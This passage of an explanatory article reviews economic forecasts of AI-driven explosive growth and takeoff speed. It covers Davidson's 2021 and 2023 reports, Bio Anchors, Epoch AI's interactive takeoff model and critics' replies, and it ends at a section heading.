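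Garfinkel and Roodman disagreed less about the future than about the past. Garfinkel thought that two jumps in human history would, by themselves, suggest a better than even chance of at least one more. Roodman noted that Hanson had used a series of jumps to predict even faster growth. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's, takes a middle position in *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, calling the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. If Garfinkel is right, another acceleration is still possible, but the historical record is no reason to expect it around 2047.

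Tom Davidson, another colleague, doubted forecasts from Roodman's fit for a different reason: the feedback from output to population ended when richer families began to have fewer children. In his 2021 report, he asked whether AI could restore that feedback.

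## Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive economic growth

Open Philanthropy funds work on risks from advanced AI, and wanted to know when such AI might arrive. Its researcher Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI in a draft forecast as AI that makes gross world product grow by roughly 20–30% a year, and put the chance of developing it by 2100 at about 80%. The world economy had been growing by about 3% a year, so this forecast was extraordinary. Davidson's job was to check whether economics gives a strong reason to reject it.

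In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth as gross world product rising by more than 30% a year. The world economy has doubled every 20 to 30 years since 1900, and at 30% growth it would double every two to three years, he writes in the accompanying blog post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). Davidson assesses only how likely growth is to exceed 30% by 2100, without defining a start or end point for takeoff. He finds no strong reason to rule this out. He considers explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain", and thinks the same of stagnation.

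### Why past automation did not speed up growth

Much of the theory came from a paper that Aghion and colleagues circulated in October 2017. They treat AI as the latest stage in a process of automation that began at least 200 years ago and runs from the spinning jenny to computer chips. On this view, a model of AI must also account for the steady growth of the twentieth century, when machines took over one task after another.

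Their explanation builds on the economist William Baumol's "cost disease". When machines take over a task, its products become cheap, and people spend a smaller share of their income on them, as has happened with food. Spending shifts to whatever is still expensive. Growth therefore depends increasingly on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

Automation still raises output, because it frees people for the remaining tasks. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and machines are so plentiful that only the human tasks limit output, then output is proportional to 1/f², where f is the share of tasks that people still do. Halving f leaves half as many human tasks, with twice as many people on each, so output quadruples. To grow by 2% a year, such an economy has to automate about 1% of its remaining tasks each year. To grow by 30% a year, it would have to automate about 12% of them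 each year and invest enough to supply the machines.

In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and workers still earn about two thirds of income even though their share of the tasks shrinks toward zero. Automation can therefore continue indefinitely without speeding up growth.

Under full automation, machines do all the work of production, so output is Y = A·K. If people invest a share s of output, capital grows at the rate s·A, minus depreciation. For example, if s is 20% and each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, capital grows by 10% a year before depreciation. If technology doubles A, the rate becomes 20%. The growth rate keeps rising for as long as technology improves, but it stays finite at every date.

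If machines instead do all the research while people still produce the goods, output reaches infinity in finite time, provided that β is below 1. With β above 1, ideas get harder to find so quickly that growth slows despite full automation. Aghion and colleagues call this a search limit, since AI might be better at finding ideas but would not increase the number of ideas there are to find.

They also doubt that superintelligence alone would make output explode. Computers have become more than 100 billion times as fast since 1943, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Power plants have improved only modestly, and thermodynamics limits how much more efficient they can get. If output depends on many physical tasks like generating power, even a mind infinitely good at thinking might add little to it.

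### How falling birth rates stopped the acceleration

Davidson begins with two trends that support different forecasts. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which suggests that growth will continue at about that rate. Growth in gross world product has accelerated over the past 10,000 years, and extending that curve, as Roodman did, produces infinite output in 2047.

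Davidson explains both trends with the feedback loop in Kremer's model, in which more people have more ideas and better ideas support more people. Until about 1880, population was what he calls "accumulable", meaning that it grew when output grew. Growth accelerated because more output led to more of every important input except land.

The feedback loop ended in the late nineteenth century with the demographic transition, when families in developed countries began to have fewer children as they got richer. Extra output still increased capital and improved technology, but it made people richer and better educated instead of increasing the labor force. Growth stopped accelerating at about the time we would expect from this explanation.

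Part of the evidence for the original loop comes from Kremer, who compared five regions that were cut off from each other around 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500 CE, their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their initial populations, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. But the regions also differed in area, climate and wildlife, so the ranking doesn't prove that population was the cause. Davidson lists better explanations of the ranking as a subject for further research.

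Growth might also have stopped accelerating because ideas became harder to find. Jones estimated a β of about 0.5 from population and income over the last 10,000 years, while data on US research in the twentieth century give a β of about 3. Davidson calculates that this change was too small to stop the acceleration. In Kremer's model, growth still accelerates at a β of 3.1 if land accounts for less than about a third of production, as it easily does in an industrial economy, so growth should have kept accelerating if population had kept responding to output. Davidson remains unsure because these models are simple and the early data are poor.

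### What changes when capital can do the work of people

AI could restore the loop, because an economy that produces more can build more AI systems. To see why this matters so much, suppose that capital does a share *a* of the work in both production and research, and people do the rest:

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

dA/dt = δ·K^a·L^(1−a)·A^(1−β)

The second line is the ideas production function with capital added and λ set to 1. Hold L fixed, and let technology improve by 1%. Output rises by 1%, people invest more, and the additional capital raises output again. Once capital has caught up, both output and capital are higher by 1/(1−a) percent. Research input, which contains capital to the power *a*, is higher by a/(1−a) percent. But the next 1% improvement in technology needs β percent more research than the last. Growth therefore accelerates only if

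a/(1−a) > β

Davidson sets β to 3, based on the US research data, and puts capital's present share at 40%.

| Share of the work that capital does | Extra research after a 1% improvement | Extra research needed for the next 1% | Growth with a fixed workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (today) | 0.67% | 3% | slows down |
| 0.6 | 1.5% | 3% | slows down |
| 0.75 | 3% | 3% | stays steady |
| 0.9 (AI replaces all labor) | 9% | 3% | accelerates |

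In the last row, the remaining 0.1 belongs to land and natural resources. At today's capital share, capital and technology reinforce each other too weakly to sustain growth without a growing number of researchers. When capital can act as labor, this feedback is three times as strong as it needs to be to sustain growth, even though ideas are getting harder to find as fast as before. If technology instead improved on a fixed schedule, as in Hanson's model, replacing labor would raise the growth rate only once.

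Aghion and colleagues had derived the same condition, in a more general form, to show that a singularity doesn't require complete automation. Their published proof contained a wrong step, but Trammell has since supplied a correct one.

The 75% threshold holds only if the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. With an elasticity below 1, growth can't keep accelerating while people remain essential to some fixed set of tasks. Davidson therefore relies less on the 75% figure than on how fast AI automates tasks. He concludes that explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, research and the adoption of new technology.

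The result also depends on which tasks AI takes over. If capital can replace labor in both production and research, growth accelerates for realistic parameter values. If it can do so only in research, acceleration again depends on β, and a β of 3 is far too high to produce it.

### Reasoning from ignorance

Two of Davidson's three arguments rely on growth models. Theories of long-run growth imply that growth accelerates when output can produce more workers, and models of the modern economy imply the same once capital can replace labor. The third argument draws on the historical record instead. World growth rose from about 0.03% a year to 0.3% over thousands of years, and then to 3% within a few hundred. People who don't know why this happened can't be confident that it won't happen again, and 120 years of steady growth is a short record compared with the millennia before it.

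Davidson built a variant of Roodman's model that gives a rough forecast for people who trust the historical pattern but not the model's details. It starts from actual recent growth instead of the much higher rate on Roodman's curve. It measures how much the growth rate changed each time GWP rose by a factor of 1.6, and applies similar changes to the present rate. The median date for the start of explosive growth moves from 2043 to 2082, and the 80% range widens from 2034–2065 to 2035–2870. Giving less weight to old data moves the median to about 2090. Because the range is so wide, the forecast supports little more than the conclusion that explosive growth can't be ruled out.

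### Why steady growth is hard to explain

Davidson also had more trouble than he expected finding a theory that predicts steady growth until 2100. In most models where technological progress results from activity within the economy, growth is exponential only if some parameter has one exact value. If it is slightly higher, output goes to infinity, and if it is slightly lower, growth fades to zero. Robert Solow criticized one such model for relying on such an unlikely value.

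One apparent exception is a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which new companies keep entering the market and spread research spending over more products. This absorbs the increasing returns that would otherwise make growth explode. Jakub Growiec, an economist who reviewed drafts of Davidson's report, suspected that this model must also contain an exact value. Davidson suggested that it was in companies' fixed costs, which rise in proportion to their technology. Peretto confirmed to him that growth would not be exponential if these costs instead rose with technology to the power 0.9. Nobody had fully worked out the mathematics, so the dispute remained open.

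Davidson assigned a probability of about 75% to semi-endogenous models explaining modern growth. These models require only that the number of researchers grows exponentially, which it roughly did in the twentieth century. It probably won't in the twenty-first, because the United Nations expects population growth to slow, and the share of people who do research can't rise forever. Growth in income per person would then slow as well. One projection from such a model puts that growth at an average of 0.45% a year until 2100, even before allowing for slower population growth.

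The same theory thus predicts stagnation if people continue to do the research and an explosion if AI takes over. Davidson's probabilities reflect this split:

| Growth of GWP per person over the rest of the century | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% for more than ten years | about 30% |
| Above 5% for more than twenty years, but never explosive | about 8% |
| Average between 1.5% and 5% | about 25% |
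| Average below 1.5% | about 40% |

Davidson reached the 30% by multiplying two estimates. He gave a 45% chance that by 2080 somebody would develop a "virtual worker", an AI system that can do any job a highly skilled person could do remotely. He gave a 60% chance that growth would then explode. He got the 60% by multiplying an 80% chance that such AI tends to cause explosive growth by a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck prevents it. In the main text, he commits only to a probability above 10%, and he writes that on a different day he might have said 15% or 60%.

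Much of the uncertainty is about AI rather than economics. A reader who is sure that virtual workers will exist by 2080 gets 60% from the same calculation.

### What the surveyed experts expected

Most forecasters gave explosive growth almost no chance. Davidson cites a 2018 survey by Christensen and colleagues in which experts predicted the average annual growth of world income per person until 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. No expert thought there was more than a 10% chance of the average exceeding 6%. If their uncertainty followed a bell curve, growth of 30% would be about 25 standard deviations above the mean.

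Davidson considered the survey the best evidence for the standard view, but he had several reservations. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. The organizers showed them growth data for only the twentieth century and did not mention AI or the longer-run acceleration of growth. They also didn't ask about outcomes with a probability below 10%, so the survey can't distinguish a 5% chance of explosive growth from no chance.

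Another problem is that the question was about average growth. Eighty years of 2% growth followed by ten years of 30% growth would average less than 5% a year, which is within the range the experts considered possible. Probably none of them had such a path in mind, but their answers are consistent with it.

Published projections of GWP are even weaker evidence against an explosion. Most of the ones Davidson found assume that technology in the leading countries will keep improving at its average rate since 1900, so they couldn't predict an acceleration even if AI were going to cause one.

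### Objections and replies

**Annual growth of 30% has no precedent.** Even China, while adopting technology from richer countries, did not sustain more than 10%. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have ruled out 3% growth in 1750, when growth had never exceeded 0.3%. His reply doesn't depend on the disputed ancient data, because a single jump in growth during the Industrial Revolution would be enough to support it. But it shows only that a lack of precedent is a poor reason to rule out 30% growth, not that such growth is likely.

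One objection is that the models predict infinite output. Davidson answers, as Roodman did, that a model can be accurate up to some limit and fail beyond it. He adds that explosive growth doesn't require infinite output. If machines do all the work and technology has reached its physical ceiling, output still grows at a rate equal to the saving rate times the level of technology, minus depreciation. If the ceiling is high enough, that rate could exceed 30% a year.

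**Research returns diminish.** The condition above already allows for diminishing returns when AI replaces labor everywhere. The search limit is a harder problem because it applies when AI has automated research but people still produce the goods. Davidson's main answer is that working out how to automate a task is itself research, so automated research would probably lead to automated production. Automating physical work would also take robots and time.

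He also points out that β is much lower in some industries, at about 0.2 for computer chips and 0.15 for machine learning software. These industries determine how much it costs to add AI workers. If AI did the research there, growth in the number of AI workers could accelerate even while research elsewhere kept getting harder. This gave later modelers a reason to study chips and software instead of the whole economy.

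**A few essential jobs that still need humans could hold back an otherwise automated economy.** A factory that makes bread and cheese automatically still can't produce sandwiches faster than someone can put them together. Jobs might still need humans because machines can't do them or because customers want a human carer or priest.

Davidson grants that this would stop growth from rising forever, but says that growth could still explode for a while. In the earlier example, with an elasticity of 0.5, suppose that people do all the tasks at first and machines then take over 90% of them. If displaced workers move into the remaining jobs, output can rise up to a hundredfold, which takes about 17 years at 30% a year. If they can't move, the limit is tenfold, which takes about nine years. Davidson expects such moves to be difficult. Either increase would be an enormous change, but both depend on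 machines taking over most tasks within a decade or two.

Davidson doubts that a preference for human workers would prevent explosive growth by itself, because any group without that preference could grow much faster than the others. The model also implies that nearly all spending would eventually go to human services and almost none to resources or weapons, and he thinks it unlikely that every country would give up power in this way.

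The economist William Nordhaus ran seven tests on US data, looking for patterns that should appear before explosive growth. Five pointed away from explosive growth. The other two pointed towards it, but the trends were so slow that it would not come until around 2100. Davidson took this as evidence against explosive growth before 2040. He thought it provided little evidence about the second half of the century, because these patterns might appear only a few decades in advance.

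Some other bottleneck could prevent explosive growth, such as regulation, raw materials, slow experiments or the time people need to adjust. Davidson replies that a single country without such limits would be enough for explosive growth, and that people already manage companies that grow by 30% a year. But those companies can hire workers and buy materials from the rest of the economy, which the whole world can't do. He writes that he spent very little time on this question, so the 25% probability he assigns to an unforeseen bottleneck is one of the least reliable numbers in the calculation.

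### The 2023 review and its critics

In September 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reexamined the arguments in *Explosive Growth from AI*, written for the research institute Epoch AI. They asked whether growth could reach about ten times the usual rate in today's leading economies once advanced AI is widely used. They concluded that this was plausible if AI could replace human labor broadly, but that high confidence was not justified. The main open questions were how strictly governments would regulate AI, how much physical bottlenecks would limit production, and how quickly automation would spread.

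Their review strengthened one part of Davidson's case by finding that AI workers can cause very fast growth without technological progress if they are cheap enough to build (see the discussion of Hanson). This result doesn't depend on β, so it holds even if research gets harder.

Two months later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) judged both reports useful as thought experiments but limited in method. Davidson had already conceded some of these limits, writing that good evidence for or against growth models is hard to get and that attempts to test them often give conflicting results. In the task model he relied on most, displaced workers find new jobs without friction, and inventing a new kind of task can only lower output, which is plainly untrue of the last two centuries.

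These weaknesses matter more for a prediction than for Davidson's original question. An economist would need a model that reliably rules out explosive growth to dismiss it, and that model would be subject to the same doubts as other growth models.

Aghion and colleagues also take the pace of automation as given, so, as Davidson noted, their model leaves out any effect of growth on automation. In his next report, he tried to model how investment and research would produce the AI systems that take over the tasks.

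## Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework and its interactive playground

In 2021 Davidson asked what would happen to growth once AI could replace workers, but he did not model how AI would reach that point. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had already taken up that question in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), which presented a forecast known as Bio Anchors, short for "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when somebody could afford that much.

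Davidson turned this forecast into a takeoff model by letting AI speed up its own development. His best-known result is that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it.

### Bio Anchors

Forecasters can measure computation, and Epoch AI describes Bio Anchors as treating it as a key bottleneck to AI progress. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic. Cotra combined three quantities:

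- the computation it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020
- the rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement
- the rate at which the largest training runs grow, as chips improve and developers spend more

Cotra estimated the first quantity from biology, for example from the computation a human brain performs during a lifetime of learning and the computation evolution might have used to produce that brain. These estimates differ enormously, and she gave a 10% chance that all of them were far too low.

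Suppose training transformative AI requires 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and better algorithms halve that requirement every 2.5 years. By 2050, twelve halvings have reduced it to about 2.4 × 10³¹ FLOP. Transformative AI becomes affordable once the largest budget for a single training run can buy the required computation.

In a table from Epoch AI, the resulting forecast is a 10% chance by 2031, a median of 2052 and a 90th percentile after 2100. Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". Open Philanthropy called the report informal, but the blogger Scott Alexander noted in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that it was 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

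Bio Anchors assumes that algorithms and chips improve at fixed exponential rates, regardless of how much of the research AI systems do. In a forum post about his draft report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson describes two major changes to this approach. He calculates progress in algorithms and chips from research spending, using the ideas production function, and he lets AI systems do part of the research before they can do all of it. He considers the result one possible quantitative version of Yudkowsky's 2013 agenda.

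### From 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does. For a plumber, this includes looking at a leak and deciding how to fix it, but not turning the wrench. The full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, weights each task by how much money people earned from doing it in 2020.

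Davidson defines AGI as AI that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, even if there are too few chips to replace everyone. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably make the necessary changes to their work within a year if they prioritized them. "Automate" means that AI can readily perform a task and that there are enough chips to run AI systems in place of everyone who does it.

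The starting point corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. World output is about $100 trillion, about half of it pays for human labor, and 20% of that half is $10 trillion. Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. With a 5% threshold, a single success such as self-driving cars could be enough to reach the starting point, and by the time AI reached a 50% threshold, it might already have transformed the world.

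These milestones describe what AI could do, which may be far ahead of what people use it for. If AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, Davidson expects about ten years between their use in 20% of economic tasks and their use in more than 95%. New technologies spread slowly, workers and companies resist replacement, and people would be cautious about handing over decisions.

Other definitions use economic output. Paul Christiano, for example, had proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson also reports economic measures, but he relies on them less because regulation or a shortage of equipment could keep output low while AI became extremely capable.

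### The effective FLOP gap

To measure how far apart the two milestones are, Davidson uses effective compute:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means algorithmic efficiency. If the algorithms of 2025 can do with one FLOP what the algorithms of 2020 needed ten to do, each FLOP in 2025 counts as ten.

The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times, or 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), but he considers anything from about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

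The training compute required for AGI limits the size of the gap. Davidson's median estimate of this requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He thought that a training run of 10²⁷ effective FLOP, about 300 times the largest one at the time, wouldn't produce AI that could do 20% of tasks. The gap therefore had to be less than 9 orders of magnitude.

Language models suggest a gap of about 5 orders of magnitude. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2, an increase of 2.5 orders of magnitude. After trying both models, Davidson guessed that two more improvements of this size might cover the gap.

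Data on human brain size suggest a much smaller gap. A 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. Making a brain ten times as large takes 24 such steps, which would add about 120 points at the same rate, and that seems more than enough. An AI model ten times as large might take 100 times as much computation to train, so the gap would be 2 OOMs. Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic.

The brain comparison also treats intelligence as a single scale. AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so they might do a fifth of all tasks long before they can do the hardest ones. Davidson points out that most people farmed in 1700, and that machines may have since taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did then, using methods that don't come close to automating the rest.

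On the other hand, automating a fifth of a job is hard because its tasks depend on each other. If companies have only a year to reorganize, AI that can usefully do part of a job may have to be nearly as capable as AI that can do all of it, which would make the gap smaller.

None of these arguments measures the gap directly, and 4 OOMs is a compromise between them. The choice matters a great deal because takeoff time is roughly the size of the gap divided by the speed at which developers cross it.

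### Eight years without help from AI

Davidson first estimates this speed assuming that nobody uses AI to do research or other work. He expects investment to rise faster once companies and governments "wake up" to the economic and strategic value of AI. The last column of the table converts his growth rates into orders of magnitude.

| What grows after wake-up | Growth rate | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
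| Share of the world's AI chips in the largest training run | 72% a year, until it reaches a cap | 0.31 |
| World spending on AI chips | doubles about every 3 years | 0.10 |
| FLOP per dollar | doubles about every 3 years at first | 0.10 |
| Software | doubles about every 2.2 years | 0.14 |

Davidson rounds the total to 0.7 OOMs a year while the share of chips is rising and to about 0.4 OOMs a year afterwards. Over a gap of 4 OOMs, the average is about 0.5 OOMs a year, so takeoff lasts 4 / 0.5 = 8 years.

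Increasing the share of the world's chips used in one training run can cover about 1 order of magnitude (OOM) of the gap before the share reaches its cap. This is a quarter of a 4-OOM gap but half of a 2-OOM gap, so halving the gap cuts takeoff from eight years to two or three. In Davidson's later results, most takeoffs shorter than a year combine a small gap with plenty of room to increase that share.

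### The Full Takeoff Model

The Full Takeoff Model replaces these fixed rates with a simulation of the world economy. At each time step, it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and converts it into the share of tasks AI can do. In the best-guess scenario, 10³² effective FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them. The model then updates software, hardware and spending, and repeats the calculation.

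Investment sets the initial pace, and it grows faster after wake-up, the point at which AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Annual growth in the labor and equipment that people put into hardware research then rises from 4% to 17%, and growth in software research labor rises from 20% to 25%. Davidson based his guesses about how fast spending could rise on the semiconductor industry, American defense and space research after the Second World War, and how quickly countries expanded munitions production in wartime.

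Davidson fitted the historical record and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Faster growth in spending takes years to have its full effect because progress depends on the total spent so far. If yearly spending starts growing by 17% instead of 5%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to start growing by 10% a year.

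For software, each doubling of cumulative spending produces about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. This ratio, called r, measures the returns to software research, and it is just above the threshold at which automated research accelerates by itself. The estimate is shaky because data on both progress and spending are poor. Davidson assumed that the efficiency of software for training AGI had been doubling every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular fields found doubling times of one to two years. Faster progress would bring AGI two to five years closer and shorten takeoff.

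Davidson also added details that the simple calculation ignores, such as the delay between designing a better chip and producing it, and the duplication of effort in larger research teams. With these details, takeoff from human investment alone lasts about 12 years instead of 8.

The next loop is automation, which Davidson models with a CES function. As in the task model he used in 2021, displaced workers move to the tasks that AI can't yet do. If people still do a share f of the tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/f when AI just keeps up with them, and by up to 1/f³ when AI does its share in unlimited quantities.

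| Share of tasks AI does | Smallest rise in output | Largest rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The exponent of 3 comes from an elasticity of substitution of two thirds. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti later used for the whole economy, automating half the tasks would multiply output by at most 2.7 instead of 8.

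The same function applies to research. AI that does half of the tasks in hardware research at least doubles the yearly research effort, which makes chips cheaper and the next training run larger. Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, partly because programmers produce so much code for AI to learn from. When AI could readily automate 20% of tasks in the economy, it might already do 40% of the tasks in AI research, which would speed up that research by a factor of about 1.8.

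Equipment limits these gains. Davidson's "wild guess" is that if AI did unlimited amounts of all cognitive work but nobody added machines, GDP would rise about sixfold and progress in hardware research about 100-fold. In software research, the possible bottleneck is instead the chips that run experiments.

Finally, higher output increases spending. If automation raises GDP growth from 3% to 7%, growth in spending on the largest training run also rises by 4 percentage points. With all the feedback loops included, takeoff in the best-guess scenario takes about 5 years instead of about 12.

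### Three years at the median

Every parameter is uncertain, so Davidson and Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations. In each one, they drew every parameter at random from a range between a conservative and an aggressive value. They linked related parameters so that, for example, the gap tends to be larger when AGI is harder to train. They also redrew any combination that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research.

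This last rule excludes many cases in which AGI is easy to train but the gap is large, and lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Median takeoff falls from five years to about four. Accounting for the possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than other work lowers it further, to about three.

The next table gives the length of takeoff in years, assuming full automation is possible by 2100. The third column uses a median training requirement of 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶. The last column is Davidson's own forecast, adjusted for what the model leaves out.

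| Percentile | Main simulations | Lower training requirement | Davidson's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

Davidson's own distribution is wider because he made two adjustments that partly cancel out at the median. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He also made takeoff about 30% longer overall, to allow for delays in collecting data, putting AI to use and moving workers to new jobs.

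Takeoff takes longer when measured by AI research alone, from when AI can do 20% of research tasks to when it can do 100%. The median is then 4.3 years in the simulations and 5 years in Davidson's forecast. This period starts earlier because AI may already do most research tasks by the time it can do 20% of all work.

### An earlier date for AGI

The simulations also gave a median date for AGI of 2043, compared with Davidson's figure of 2053 for Bio Anchors. Both models use the same distribution for the training requirement. The comparison understates the difference, because automating all cognitive work is harder than achieving the transformative AI that Cotra forecast.

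The earlier date comes from faster growth in spending, research by AI systems that fall short of AGI, and a tradeoff between training and thinking time. OpenAI had found that generating 100 answers to a math problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson calculated that by the time anyone could train AGI, there would be enough chips to run trillions of AI systems. Less capable systems might do the same work at an earlier date by using those chips to think longer. This tradeoff shortens his best-guess timeline by about five years.

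If AGI takes a given amount of computation to train, a larger gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner, because weaker but still useful systems arrive earlier and have longer to speed up research. In Davidson's model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed AGI by three years.

Davidson expected the next step, from AGI to AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to take less than a year unless people chose to slow down. In one of his examples, 20,000 researchers double software efficiency in two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI arrives, the next doubling is 100 times harder and takes 4 million researcher-years. If the chips that trained the AGI can run 100 million copies of it as researchers, the copies would finish in about two weeks if they worked perfectly in parallel and never waited for experiments. Davidson allows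 up to a month. He thought it more likely than not that software progress would then keep accelerating until AI's total cognitive output had grown by several orders of magnitude, even without more chips.

### The playground

Epoch AI wrote the model's code, ran the simulations and built a public website. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the site, which has a "playground" where users can change the training requirement, the gap, the returns to research, the growth of investment, the strength of bottlenecks and dozens of smaller parameters. The site then redraws the graphs and recalculates the dates. It also offers ready-made conservative, best-guess and aggressive settings, a full mathematical description and the results of the Monte Carlo runs. The code is open, so critics could inspect the model as well as adjust it.

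Epoch AI also tested which parameters most affect takeoff speed. The training requirement had the largest effect, followed by the gap, the penalty for adding more researchers at once, and the returns to software research.

The playground made it easier for people to see where they disagreed. For example, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo preferred a training requirement of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and a gap of two orders of magnitude, both far below Davidson's best guesses. Someone who found Kokotajlo's forecast too fast could look for which input made it so fast instead of arguing about "fast" and "slow" takeoff.

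Alexander tried many settings when he reviewed the report in 2023. Most changes moved the date of AGI, but few removed the final acceleration. To remove it, he had to make extra researchers almost useless, let bottlenecks dominate, or switch to the conservative settings. The acceleration is therefore robust within the model, but his trials didn't test the loops themselves, which are the same at every setting.

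Davidson presented his draft at the Centre for the Governance of AI in March 2023 (GovAI, *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*). He gave feedback on later work such as *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*. That model suggests that raising investment before takeoff makes takeoff faster only if investment would not have reached its maximum anyway. A later commenter on Davidson's forum post called his model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

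### What the model leaves out

Davidson lists several omissions from the model. It leaves out training data, so it can't represent a shortage of good examples for AI to learn from. It also assumes that people use AI as soon as it is profitable and that displaced workers move to other tasks immediately. Both assumptions make early AI systems speed up progress more in the model than they probably would in reality.

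The framework also assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the methods of 2020, given a few years to adapt them, and that new algorithms only reduce that amount. The estimated training requirement could be far too low if AGI requires a fundamentally different approach. If somebody discovers a much better approach, AI could cross the whole gap within months.

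Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI took this second possibility seriously, partly because humans became so much more capable than chimpanzees over a short stretch of evolution. Davidson put the chance of a jump of more than ten years' progress around the human level at about 6%. He argued that takeoff could be fast even without such a jump, since continuous progress can still be very steep. He disagreed on this point with Christiano, who had argued in 2018 that takeoff would probably be both continuous and slow.

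Davidson's main argument against a very slow takeoff is that AI worth trillions of dollars a year would attract huge investment and speed up research. That makes a takeoff of more than ten years hard to explain unless training AGI takes an enormous amount of computation. However, this conclusion depends on the omissions above. If the last tasks require data that nobody has collected, takeoff could take decades even if the computation is affordable.

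Davidson also raised a historical objection to his own model. AI took decades to go from beginner level to beating the best players in chess, Go and checkers, so it may seem unlikely to get through most jobs in less than ten years. He replied that investment in those programs grew more slowly and that AI did not help to develop them. He added that the model concerns people who are paid for their work, and professional players cover a much narrower range of skill than all players. He still considered the objection important enough to need more research.

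### Arguments for a longer timeline

In *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Trent Kannegieter (2023) accepted the model's feedback loops but gave five reasons why they would run more slowly. First, he expected AI-generated text to pollute the internet, and copyright lawsuits and labor agreements to restrict what data developers could use. Davidson agreed about the direction of the effect, but replied that AI-generated data might be better than random internet text.

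Kannegieter also argued that more computation would not teach the models of 2023 to reason about unfamiliar situations. He cited tests in which they failed at multiplication, confused correlation with causation and solved at most 31% of a set of visual puzzles. Davidson thought many of these problems would lessen as models got larger, though full automation might need new algorithms. Later models have far surpassed those test scores, so this evidence no longer supports a long delay.

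The third argument concerns the penalty for adding researchers, which corresponds to λ in the ideas production function. Davidson set λ at 0.7. Kannegieter cited machine learning estimates of only 0.02 to 0.13 and added that rival companies and countries often duplicate each other's work. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 in the playground delayed full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter who used other settings got a delay of only two or three years.

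Davidson replied that when he chose his growth rates for investment, he had often been thinking about how fast the number of researchers could grow, and had not accounted for rising salaries. When spending on a field rises, some of the money goes to higher pay, which makes the penalty look larger than it is. He also expected that AI researchers, unlike human ones, would not get worse on average as their number grew. Finally, he pointed out that a low λ makes fast researchers more valuable. If λ is 0.1, ten times as many researchers produce only 26% more, but researchers who think ten times as fast may produce close to ten times as much. Developers could therefore run fewer AI systems at higher speed, as long as research doesn't have to wait for experiments.

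Kannegieter thought the model exaggerated the effect of automation on GDP, because companies may adopt AI that is cheaper but worse than the workers it replaces, and because those workers may not find equally productive jobs. Davidson conceded that his assumptions about GDP were "aggressive and unrealistic". He doubted that this mattered much, since the share of GDP invested in AI affects progress more than the size of GDP, although it would matter if low growth delayed wake-up.

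Finally, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could destroy the factories that make most advanced chips and set hardware back by about 20 months. Kannegieter cited an April 2023 survey in which international relations scholars put the chance of an attack within a year at nearly 24% on average. No attack came within that year, but the model still cannot represent such a shock.

### Objections to the structure and the numbers

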